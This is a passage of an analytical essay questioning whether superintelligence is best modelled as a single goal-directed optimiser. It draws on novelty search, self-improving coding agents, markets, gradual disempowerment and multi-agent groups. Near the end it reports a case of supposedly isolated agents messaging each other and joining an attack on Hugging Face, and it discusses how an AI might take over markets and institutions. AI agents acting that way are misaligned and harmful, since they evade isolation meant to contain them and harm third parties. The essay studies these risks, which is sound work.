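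*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found a similar pattern across 11 families of models. Successful runs of a task tend to use the same tools in similar ways, and random variation can make a capable agent deviate from them. The deviation appeared to build up gradually instead of starting with one bad mistake, though this conclusion depends on treating the variation between runs as pure chance. Such failures are variance in the sense of the hot mess study, and developers can try to fix them by monitoring an agent and correcting it when it strays. That correction would make the agent pursue its assigned target more reliably, whether or not the target was a good one.

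## Finding results that nobody was aiming at

The first half of the critique of the optimisation model is that some results come only from processes that don't aim at them. Some goals lie behind obstacles that an agent can get round only by first moving away from the goal. Correcting the agent whenever it strays makes sense if straying only wastes time, but here it would stop the agent from reaching the goal. The best-known evidence comes from a simulated robot in a maze.

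### Searching for novelty

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compared two ways of breeding the neural networks that steered the robot. Both used an evolutionary method that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. The ordinary way scores a network by how close the robot is to the exit when its time runs out. *Novelty search* scores it by how far the robot stops from where other robots have stopped:

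1. Each network drives a robot for a fixed time, and the program records where the robot stops.
2. The program finds the *k* nearest stopping places among the current population and an archive of past robots. The network's novelty is the average distance to them.
3. If the novelty is above a threshold, the network joins the archive.
4. The networks with the highest novelty reproduce, with random changes, and the cycle starts again.

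In the maze, the program used squared distances. Suppose earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor, and *k* is 2. A robot that stops at 4 metres has a novelty of (1 + 4) ÷ 2 = 2.5, and one that stops at 8 metres has a novelty of (25 + 36) ÷ 2 = 30.5. The position of the exit doesn't affect these scores. The program checked whether a robot had reached the exit only so that it could end the search.

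Lehman and Stanley used two mazes with dead ends that lead close to the exit. In the harder maze, a robot has to pass through areas much further from the exit before it can reach it. They also tried choosing parents at random, and later removed two outer walls from the harder maze so that robots could wander off.

| Successful runs | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze, two walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
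| Novelty search | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Rewarding closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Random choice of parents | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | – |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal was no better than choosing parents at random. (The paper gives three successes for it in one passage and four in a later one.) Even in the medium maze, it was slower than novelty search, needing about 56,000 trials on average against 18,000.

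The same comparison with a simulated two-legged robot gave a smaller difference. Novelty search rewards falling over in a new way, but once the robot has tried the easy ways to fall, it has to stay upright to do anything new. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.0 metres on average, against 2.9 metres for those bred to walk as far as possible.

### Why progress can mislead

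Lehman and Stanley compare the problem to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone pulls their fingers apart. To get free, they first have to push their fingers together, which looks like the opposite of progress.

The hard maze poses a similar difficulty. Suppose a dead end stops 2 metres short of the exit, and the only real route passes a corner 14 metres from the exit. A robot that stops in the dead end scores better than one that gets as far as the corner. Breeding for closeness to the exit will discard the second robot, although its descendants had the better chance of getting out. The corner is a *stepping stone*, an intermediate result from which the goal can be reached. Selecting by a measure of progress preserves a stepping stone only if it resembles the goal in the respect being measured. The stepping stones to inventions often lack that resemblance. The magnetron,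 which produces the heat in a microwave oven, came from work on radar, and nobody looking for faster ways to cook in 1940 would have counted it as progress.

Measuring distance along the corridors would solve the maze. The corner might then be 20 metres from the exit and the dead end 35. But calculating those distances requires knowing the route, which the search was supposed to find. Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to identify the stepping stones in advance.

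Novelty search also depends on good choices by its designers. With two of the maze's outer walls missing, a robot can always stop at a new spot in the empty space outside without learning anything about the maze. Lehman and Stanley also tried describing each robot's behaviour only by its distance from the exit, which treated robots in quite different places as doing the same thing. Novelty search then succeeded in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. A poor choice of which differences count can be almost as harmful as a misleading goal.

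They warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. It does not tend to improve a solution once it has found one, so they suggest using it to find rough solutions and an ordinary objective to refine them. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) instead splits an objective into several and uses lexicase selection, which chooses parents by applying the criteria one after another in random order. This can solve misleading problems without deliberately maintaining variety. The maze result is therefore strong evidence against following one crude measure of progress, but much weaker evidence against having a goal.

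### Open-endedness

Novelty search can run out of interesting things to do. Researchers use the term *open-ended* for a process that keeps producing new and usable results, as science and technology seem to. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a definition that depends on an observer. She watches a series of products, such as designs for aircraft, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be her expected error in predicting product number *T* after seeing the first *t*. The process is open-ended for her if it meets two conditions:

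- **Novelty:** for every *T* after *t*, there is a still later product *T*′ with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
- **Learnability:** ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*.

Suppose an engineering student has seen ten designs, and her expected error on the twentieth is 5. The first condition requires her expected error to be above 5 on some later design. The second requires her error on the twentieth to fall below 5 if she sees a few more designs first.

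Static on a television fails the first condition, because it gets no harder to predict once she has learned how random it is. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails the second, because seeing past channels doesn't help her predict the next one. Whether a system meets the conditions also depends on the observer. A mouse would learn nothing from the aircraft designs, and an alien who had mastered aeronautics would find nothing new in them.

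When a process has a known target, an observer can predict the result without knowing the route. In an open-ended process, some future products will surprise her however long she has watched. A process can have both properties. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because its training kept producing ways of playing that could beat even experts who had studied the earlier ones. But AlphaGo always aimed to win at Go, so an observer could expect it to win without being able to predict its moves, as with Deep Blue.

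"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" argues that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. By definition, such an AI would perform a wide range of tasks better than any human. Probably no one could efficiently collect all the data this requires in advance, the paper argues, so the system would have to propose ideas, test them and build on the results, as scientists do. This is a good argument that superhuman AI needs to make discoveries, but it is less convincing about open-endedness in the paper's strict sense, which requires that the system never stop producing surprises. A system could surpass people at everything and then stop discovering. The paper does allow for a weaker version that lasts a limited time. For example, an agent trained on 25 billion variations of simulated games kept acquiring surprising abilities for about a month before it levelled off.

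Their argument also doesn't show that the discoveries require a system without a target, since AlphaGo had one. But they point out that open-ended systems often lack a well-defined objective that somebody could modify. If such a system went wrong, its designers could not fix it by giving it a better goal.

### An archive of coding agents

Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests and adds an archive like the one in novelty search.

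The system starts with one coding agent that runs on a fixed language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive. That agent reads its own test records, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The new agent then takes a programming test. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

An agent is more likely to become a parent if it has a high score and few children. As a simplified example, suppose an agent's chance of being picked is proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 40 per cent and has three children gets a weight of 10. One that scores 30 per cent and has no children gets a weight of 30, so the system is three times as likely to pick it.

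After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench, up from 20 per cent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language model stayed the same, so the gains came from changes such as more precise editing tools and making several attempts at a problem. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents.

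When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, the system always modified its most recent working version. It did worse on both tests because one bad change made later improvements harder. This shows the value of being able to return to earlier versions, but it doesn't cleanly test whether aiming at a goal is harmful. The system without an archive kept its latest agent rather than its best, so it also lost a way of pursuing a high score. The full system used test scores to choose parents, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is still tied to a single objective, unlike truly open-ended processes.

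*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that can also edit its procedure for proposing improvements, and reports gains in coding, reviewing papers, designing rewards for robots and grading mathematical solutions. The system made little or no progress when either self-improvement or archive-based exploration was removed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls such systems fully open-ended, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish unbounded improvement. They fixed the tasks, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

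Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, is designed to measure the value of stepping stones. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by the productivity of a *clade*, an agent together with its descendants. An agent that scores 20 per cent can then rank above one that scores 40 per cent if its descendants do better. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the machine's designers proved that, under reasonable assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's machine. A measure of progress can therefore capture the value of stepping stones in principle, but in practice the true value depends on descendants that do not exist yet.

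### Does natural selection have a target?

Natural selection inspired all these programs, and Yudkowsky counts it as a clear case of an optimisation process. Lehman and Stanley describe natural selection as a search with no final objective.

The argument that natural selection optimises starts from how reliably it favours whatever reproduces best. Suppose 1 bacterium in 10,000 carries a gene for resistance to a drug, and resistant bacteria leave 1 per cent more descendants per generation than the others. The odds of carrying the gene are multiplied by 1.01 each generation, so half the population will carry it after about 926 generations. The larger the advantage, the less time this takes. A doctor who keeps using the same drug can predict resistance without knowing which mutation will provide it, which is the kind of prediction the optimisation model is supposed to make possible.

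But the ranking that selection follows can change as the population changes. Consider trees that compete for light, with the following numbers of surviving seeds:

| | Among short neighbours | Among tall neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Short tree | 10 | 5 |
| Tall tree | 12 | 8 |

Tall trees do better whatever their neighbours are like, so they take over. Once all the trees are tall, each leaves 8 seeds, down from 10 when all were short. Selection favoured the fitter tree at every step and made the whole forest less productive. In other cases, selection favours rare traits, which lose their advantage as they become common. So "maximise fitness" doesn't describe a fixed set of states that the population moves towards.

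Some of what evolution produces may not come from selection. Lehman and Stanley cite a controversial view in biology that the growth of complexity is mostly passive. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that life began near the minimum complexity a cell needs to reproduce, so random change had more room to go up than down. In a toy version without selection, many lineages start at the minimum and move one level up or down at random at each step, except that those at the minimum can only go up. After 100 steps, they average about eight levels above the minimum, and roughly 1 per cent are more than 24 levels above it. Others go further and argue that strong selection holds innovation back, because it removes the temporarily worse forms that lead to something new.

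If selection is an optimiser, traits that affect reproduction should become well suited to a stable environment, and different populations should find similar solutions to the same problem. If it instead has no fixed target, nobody should be able to predict from "fitness" what life will look like in a hundred million years, and weaker selection should sometimes produce more innovation. Both sets of predictions are plausible because they concern different timescales. Yudkowsky's own condition, that a target must stay the same for longer than it takes to observe, holds for the bacteria but not for the whole history of life.

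### Targets that form as a mind thinks

A mind might, like evolution, acquire its aims as it goes along. The alignment researcher Kaarel Hänni defends a view of this kind in *An Advent of Thought* (2025), a set of eight notes whose theses include "thinking can only be infinitesimally understood" and "alignment is infinite". He distinguishes finite problems, such as building a particular kind of house, from endeavours like mathematics, in which any amount of progress leaves almost everything still to do. He thinks working out how to think is also endless.

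His examples from mathematics show how thinking produces new things to think about. People counted and measured things before they treated numbers as objects in their own right. Calculating with numbers then led to the idea of a function, and work on functions led to the idea of spaces of functions. Someone who could only count sheep could not have aimed to solve a differential equation, because she lacked the concepts needed to form that aim.

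Hänni therefore rejects the picture of a mind converging on a final point, including the idea of a basin of attraction for alignment. He prefers to imagine understanding as a blob that expands into more and more dimensions. Most of the blob is always near its surface, which represents the things the mind only half understands. In a three-dimensional ball, 27 per cent of the volume lies in the outer tenth of the radius, and in 100 dimensions 99.997 per cent does. Any particular idea can become clear over time while most ideas remain confused.

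This is a metaphor, not evidence about how minds grow. Hänni is typically at least 85 per cent confident in each of his claims, but he worries that he is wrong about all of them. His eight notes are about thinking, and he planned ten more on values. So the notes support the possibility that a mind's goals will keep changing, but they don't establish it.

Steven Byrnes replied that a finite, understandable learning algorithm can find the infinitely many things there are to learn and the infinitely many useful ways of thinking. He argues that the human genome builds such an algorithm into the brain. The algorithm has settings with no single correct value, such as how long to retain a memory, but many values will work. Nobody found the best settings for AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, and it still became superhuman. Byrnes says that if better settings had halved the number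 of practice games, that might have saved 12 hours.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence requires a complete theory of thinking. It helps less in predicting what a superintelligence would aim at. Byrnes compares the choice of settings to a Bayesian's starting beliefs, which stop mattering after enough observations. But as Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise, observations don't by themselves correct goals, so small differences in how a system learns could still leave it with different goals.

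Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whom Hänni names among his main influences, asks more generally what determines a mind's effects on the world, without assuming that the answer is a goal. The rules of chess and the programmers' definition of winning explain most of Deep Blue's effects, but what its programmers specified may explain only a small part of the effects of a mind that learns new concepts. Suppose an AI learns to keep people alive from examples of ordinary patients only, and later discovers how to freeze a dying person and perhaps revive them in a century. If its training doesn't settle whether the frozen person counts as alive, its effects will depend on how it extends the concept, and even an observer who knew its original goal perfectly could not predict them.

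### Novelty as a target

Defenders of the optimisation model can reply that novelty search does have a target. Lehman and Stanley write that it "explicitly maximizes novelty", and *Objectives Are All You Need* likewise describes it as optimising for novelty. A place scores lower once robots have been there, so the program has no fixed ranking of places. But it does have a simple preference over histories, in which visiting more of the maze is better. Knowing this preference, one could predict that the robots would spread out and that, in an enclosed maze, one of them would probably find the exit. The robots did spread out, while those bred for closeness crowded around the dead ends.

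In larger spaces, though, we can predict very little from a system's preference for novelty. Suppose a system can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different designs and has already produced a million. Knowing that the next design will be new rules out only that million and leaves about 10³⁰. The reply shows that novelty search is an optimisation process, but it doesn't show that anyone can use the search's target to predict what it will discover.

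Lehman and Stanley chose to run the search, however. They wanted a robot to reach the exit, and they set the program to stop when one did. If we count the researchers and the program as one system, the exit is its target. The same goes for the coding agents and their test scores. This point doesn't apply to natural selection, because nobody chose to run it.

The best reply is that a superintelligence could use open-ended search as a means to its goal. The method that failed in the maze experiment followed straight-line distance to the exit. An agent with a map would ignore that distance when it needed to get round a wall, and an agent without one could run novelty search in a simulation, keep an archive of what it found and return to its goal when something useful turned up. Since new knowledge helps with almost any ambitious goal, instrumental convergence suggests that a superintelligence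 would do a lot of open-ended research.

This reply convincingly removes any reason to expect that a system with a target must be worse at discovery than one without. But even on this account, knowing the target lets us predict only which discoveries the system will keep and use, not what they will be. Someone who knew how the Darwin Gödel Machine selected parent agents could have predicted higher test scores, but not that it would invent a finer-grained editing tool.

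The reply also assumes that the target stays the same throughout the search. This was easy to ensure in the coding experiments, because the agents had no control over the tests. A superintelligence that revised its own concepts would have to preserve its target through those revisions. Instrumental convergence gives it a reason to do so, but it might not know how to translate its goal into concepts that didn't exist when the goal was formed.

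## Outcomes produced by many interacting systems

Even a superintelligence that kept its target as its concepts changed would share the world with other systems, some perhaps just as capable. The rest of the critique is that the future may depend less on what any of these systems aims at than on how they interact. For example, drivers who are all trying to get home quickly can produce a traffic jam that none of them intended.

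### Prices nobody chose

Markets are the most familiar case. Suppose five people each want a bag of coffee, and five growers each have one to sell. The most the buyers would pay is $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2. The least the growers would accept is $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. At a price of $3, four people want to buy but only two growers will sell, so buyers offer more. At $8, four growers want to sell but only two people will buy, so growers undercut one another. The price settles between $5 and $6, where three people buy and three growers sell. Nobody chose that price, and none of the ten needed to know anyone else's limit.

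This small market behaves like an optimiser. If bidding starts at the wrong price, the price soon returns to the same range. The three buyers value the coffee they buy at $24 in total and the three growers value it at $9, so trade creates $15 of value, more than any other way of distributing the bags would.

But the total counts only wants that people can pay for. If the first buyer loses her job and can afford only $1, the price falls to between $4 and $5, and only the buyers with limits of $8 and $6 get coffee, even though she wants it as much as before. The market's target therefore depends on people's incomes, which the market itself changes over the years. As with natural selection, the target is useful for short-term predictions but changes over long periods.

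### Two firms and a result neither wants

Competition can also produce results that everyone involved dislikes. Suppose two delivery firms plan their routes with AI, and each must decide whether to pay people to check the plans. A firm that drops its checks can cut prices and take customers from a rival that keeps them, but it will have more accidents. If both drop their checks, neither gains customers and both have more accidents. The table gives their yearly profits in millions of dollars, with the first firm's profit first.

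| | Second firm keeps checks | Second firm drops checks |
|---|---|---|
| First firm keeps checks | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First firm drops checks | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each firm earns $1 million more by dropping its checks, whatever the other does, so both drop them. Each then earns $2 million, although each would have earned $3 million if both had kept their checks. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each firm makes the best choice for its own profit, but both end up with their third-best outcome out of four. If all four outcomes were equally likely by default, this result would score only about 0.4 bits on either firm's ranking.

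By Flint's definition, which draws the boundary around the whole system, the pair counts as one optimising system. Wherever the firms start, they end up without checks, and if a court forces one of them to restore its checks for a month, it drops them again once the month ends. It is harder to say what the pair optimises. The number of firms without checks fits, because every change that raises a firm's own profit also raises that number. Combined profit doesn't fit, because it is lowest when neither firm has checks. Ranked by the number of firms without checks, the outcome scores the full 2 bits. But neither firm cares about that number, and we found it only after working out what the firms would do, so it doesn't help us to predict them.

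A group of optimisers need not optimise anything as a group. Suppose one shop wants its window to look like its rival's, and the rival wants the two to look different. They may go through the same few displays forever. Each change pleases the shop that makes it, but because the pairs of displays repeat, no fixed ranking can place each new pair above the last.

An outsider can change the result even if the firms still care only about profit. Suppose a regulator fines any firm without checks $2 million. If its rival keeps the checks, a firm now earns $3 million by keeping them too and $2 million by dropping them. If its rival drops them, the firm earns $1 million by keeping them and nothing by dropping them. Both firms therefore keep their checks.

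Many institutions steer outcomes by fixing rules and roles instead of aiming at each result. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, give the example of a courtroom, which works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. They want similar institutions for AI agents because they doubt that training each one through human feedback can scale to billions of agents.

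### Many services instead of one mind

Studies of superintelligence usually treat AI as the mind of a rational agent that pursues utility. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) points out that this idea began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposes that superhuman ability could instead come from *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each perform particular tasks.

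Drexler argues in his 2019 workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, that AI systems come from research and development and perform tasks. Research and development is also a set of tasks, so AI can automate it. Technology then improves the process that produces technology, without relying on one agent that rewrites itself. The collection of AI services is general because it can develop a new service for any new task.

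Suppose a town needs a bridge. One service proposes designs, another tests their strength, a third estimates their cost, and the council picks a design. If the river has an unusual bed that none of these services can model, another service builds a new one that can. Together the services might design better bridges than any engineer, but none of them needs a preference about the state of the world. The council sets the goal. Drexler doesn't exclude agents, which are one class of product that such a collection of services could supply.

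In a summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Shah objects that this division of labour may not last. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained on a whole task overtook systems that people had assembled from separate parts. Shah therefore doubts that services will remain competitive, but expects them to come first because they need less computing power. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) argues that very capable services would be hard to make safe, while weaker ones would be hard to combine into something competitive.

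Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler thought his abstract model fitted the facts quite well, although language models had developed in ways he hadn't expected. Developers now build many services on a few general models, which supports Drexler's view of how people use AI and Shah's view of how they make it. It also means that the services may share faults, so a service that checks another's work may miss the other's mistakes because it makes them too.

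### Losing influence without a takeover

The town's bridge depends on the council's ability to make decisions and pay for them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose this kind of influence without any AI trying to take it from them. People influence the economy, the state and culture deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But Kulveit and his co-authors think it matters more that these systems have always needed people to function.

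In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP and labour receives about 60 per cent, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. If AI does the work, wages disappear and producers turn to whoever still has money. States funded by oil revenue already have less reason to listen to citizens than states funded by taxes on their citizens, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits might resemble the oil states. An automated army also has no human soldiers who might refuse an order. An ideology that ruined its followers used to disappear with them, but one that AI systems could spread could survive without them.

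Competition drives this process because firms that keep people in charge of decisions fall behind firms that don't. Some remedies only move the problem elsewhere. For example, taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would make citizens dependent on a government that no longer depends on them. All this could happen even if each AI does what its user asks. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to pursue existing rewards, such as profit, more effectively than people do, so optimisation is part of the mechanism they describe, but nobody has to aim at disempowering anyone.

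*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that, unless AI is misaligned, this process concentrates power in a few people rather than disempowering everyone. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. The leaders of a few governments and companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to agree on a response.

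They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes agreement easier. Suppose the delivery firms decide each year whether to keep their checks, and each will drop its checks for good if the other ever does. A firm that drops its checks first gains $1 million that year and loses $1 million in every later year. Keeping the checks is worthwhile if the firm values each year's profit at least half as much as the previous year's.

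The post estimates that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. That estimate is a guess, but the argument about owners is a good reason to doubt that everyone would lose control. Even if that argument is right, most people would still be left without influence because of pressures that nobody designed. The argument also assumes that AI will serve individual people, but companies and governments deploy much of it, and a system that faithfully serves an organisation may not serve the people who nominally run it.

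Another objection comes from sociology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that the feedback in such scenarios only makes matters worse, as if societies would slide towards catastrophe without organising any resistance. People also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. The expectation of superintelligence might similarly cause an upheaval before any superintelligence exists. Jedlička is right that these reactions could redirect the process, but he doesn't estimate their strength, so his argument adds possible futures without showing which is likely.

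### Values or competition

The dispute about gradual disempowerment reflects a more general disagreement over whether the values of powerful systems or the competition between them will shape the long run. The optimisation model is most useful if values shape it, because the future then depends on the goals of the systems that prevail.

The argument that systems' values still shape the outcome is that a capable system can foresee where competition leads. Whether it wants to build cathedrals or make paperclips, it will fail if its rivals overtake it. It can therefore compete as hard as its rivals at first and spend its resources on its own goal later. If every system does this, competition doesn't favour any particular goal.

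Competition may favour systems that don't preserve their goals, because preserving a goal may take resources. A system has to design successors and send out copies, and to preserve its goal it has to check that they share it. Suppose two lines of AI systems start with equal resources. One doubles its resources every year and doesn't check its successors' goals. The other checks carefully and ends each year with a tenth less than it would have had otherwise, so it grows by 80 per cent a year. After 20 years, the careful line has about 11 per cent of their combined resources.

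However, this growth may not serve the careless line's original goal, because its successors could have different goals. Competition favours both fast growth and successors that resemble the original, and together these pressures might favour systems that only partly preserve their goals. A system without rivals could escape this competition, unless its own parts began to compete.

The outcome depends mainly on how much checking reduces the careful line's resources. If it reduced them by a thousandth each year instead of a tenth, the careful line would still have 49.5 per cent of the total after 20 years. Nobody knows how large the reduction would be for systems that redesign themselves.

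### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that discussions of superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They think institutions and the slow spread of new technology will limit how quickly AI gains power. Factories, for example, benefited little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work.

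Grace illustrates the distinction with Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of Bob's power comes from the knowledge and organisation of other people. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with someone as brilliant as John von Neumann working on it. We shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than any person to match a whole society.

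Companies already combine the abilities of many people and machines. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described the chip-maker Intel as a superintelligence that improves itself. Intel's faster chips helped its engineers design still faster ones, but the company's growth slowed as it got larger. Vinding argues elsewhere that if everyone woke up with an IQ of 200, cars and power stations would work no better than the day before. By his estimate, most such machines already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the efficiency that physics allows, so even perfect designs could make them only about 2.5 to 7 times as efficient.

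Grace also tests the usual argument for AI risk by replacing "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, seek power and can do things that no individual can. They cause serious problems, but few people expect them to kill everyone. A defender of the argument can answer that corporations consist of people, or are not smart or coherent enough. Grace argues that the case for AI risk then has to rely explicitly on those differences.

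The main objection is that intelligence may be very useful for acquiring power. An AI doesn't have to start where Alice did, because it can read much of what Bob's society has written down. Grace guesses that AI would be better than people both at absorbing this knowledge and at coordinating. Developers could also run a hundred thousand copies, which would be more like staffing the Manhattan Project than adding one physicist to it. Institutions might still withhold money, legal rights and access to equipment. The distinction between intelligence and power is therefore a reason to expect delay, but its length depends on what people let these systems do.

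### The group as the unit

When a hundred thousand copies cooperate, it is unclear whether the superintelligence is each copy or all of them together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) suggests that general intelligence may first appear in a group whose members individually lack it. For instance, four agents might together produce a financial report that none could produce alone, with one finding company filings, another extracting the figures, a third analysing the trends, and a coordinator combining the results.

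Such a group might act like a firm, with aims that differ from its members' aims, or like a market, in which prices coordinate agents that have no common aim. There may be no clear moment when it becomes generally intelligent. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across many fields, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

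Evans and colleagues extend the idea to a single model's reasoning. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate between different perspectives, with questions and corrections, and that encouraging this debate improves accuracy. Rewarding models only for correct answers was enough to increase the behaviour. This is evidence that debate helps with hard problems, but it also fits the optimisation model, because training towards a simple target produced the debate.

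Groups of agents don't always outperform single agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 configurations, using the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. On financial reasoning, a group with a central coordinator did 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of group did worse, by 39 to 70 per cent. Dividing a fixed budget leaves each agent with less capacity, and agents lose information when they summarise their work for one another. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites other studies in which the benefits of adding agents levelled off or reversed.

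Organisation also affects how mistakes spread. If four agents work in sequence and each is right 90 per cent of the time, all four are right only 66 per cent of the time. If a checker corrects three-quarters of the errors at each stage, the figure rises to 90 per cent. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, groups of independent agents amplified errors about 17-fold, while groups with a central coordinator amplified them about 4-fold.

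These results undermine the idea that a group is automatically more capable than its members. But they support treating the group as a unit for prediction, because the same models performed very differently when arranged differently. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that even perfectly aligned agents can fail together, for example by agreeing too early on a wrong answer. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that safety is partly a property of the institutions in which agents operate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) examines a case in which many supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages during a cybersecurity test, and many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether the attacker in this case was each agent or the whole group.

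### Using the process or replacing it

Defenders of the optimisation model can reply that markets, states and groups of agents are just part of the environment for a sufficiently capable optimiser. It would model them as it models the weather, then use them or replace them with something that served its target better.

Using a market can require little knowledge. Suppose a new buyer in the coffee market will pay any price for two bags. The price rises to between $7 and $8, and the person who would have paid $6 goes without. The new buyer has changed who gets coffee without knowing anyone else's limit, but she needed money to do it. Likewise, anyone with the authority to impose the $2 million fine can decide whether the delivery firms keep their checks. Both examples require control over something that other people value or fear. Intelligence might help someone get that control but doesn't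 guarantee it.

Predicting a whole society is much harder. If the error in a forecast doubles every week, forecasting ten weeks further ahead requires initial measurements about a thousand times as accurate. People also change their behaviour when they learn of a prediction, as the bank's customers did. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will ever be much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the remaining error may be unavoidable.

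An optimiser can manage with worse predictions if it adjusts its actions often, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast. But it has to be able to act before a problem grows too large. This is easier when the response is a price change that software can make in milliseconds than when it is a new power station that takes years to build. Rivals with similar abilities can also respond just as quickly. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defence lawyers, with the balance between them much the same as before.

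To replace the coffee market, a planner would need to know all ten limits. The buyer who would pay $10 has a reason to claim a limit of $6 if a higher figure would cost her more. An AI might infer the true limits from people's past behaviour better than any human planner could, but it would have to keep updating them as people's circumstances changed. AI would also have advantages as an organiser. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI agents can exchange information very quickly and may be copies of one model, and that a coordinator could deal with each agent directly instead of through layers of managers. However, they expect cheap specialised systems to remain better value than one very capable system for most tasks.

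The experiments with groups give each side some support. A single agent did best on the planning task, but a coordinator did better on financial reasoning by using other agents. However, these were small tasks with fixed rules, no one tried to stop the agents, and no AI has yet tried to run an economy against opposition. The reply therefore shows that an optimiser could in principle take over these processes, but not how capable it would have to be. Until one did, anyone predicting the outcome would need to know its rivals, its resources and the rules constraining it, as well as its target.
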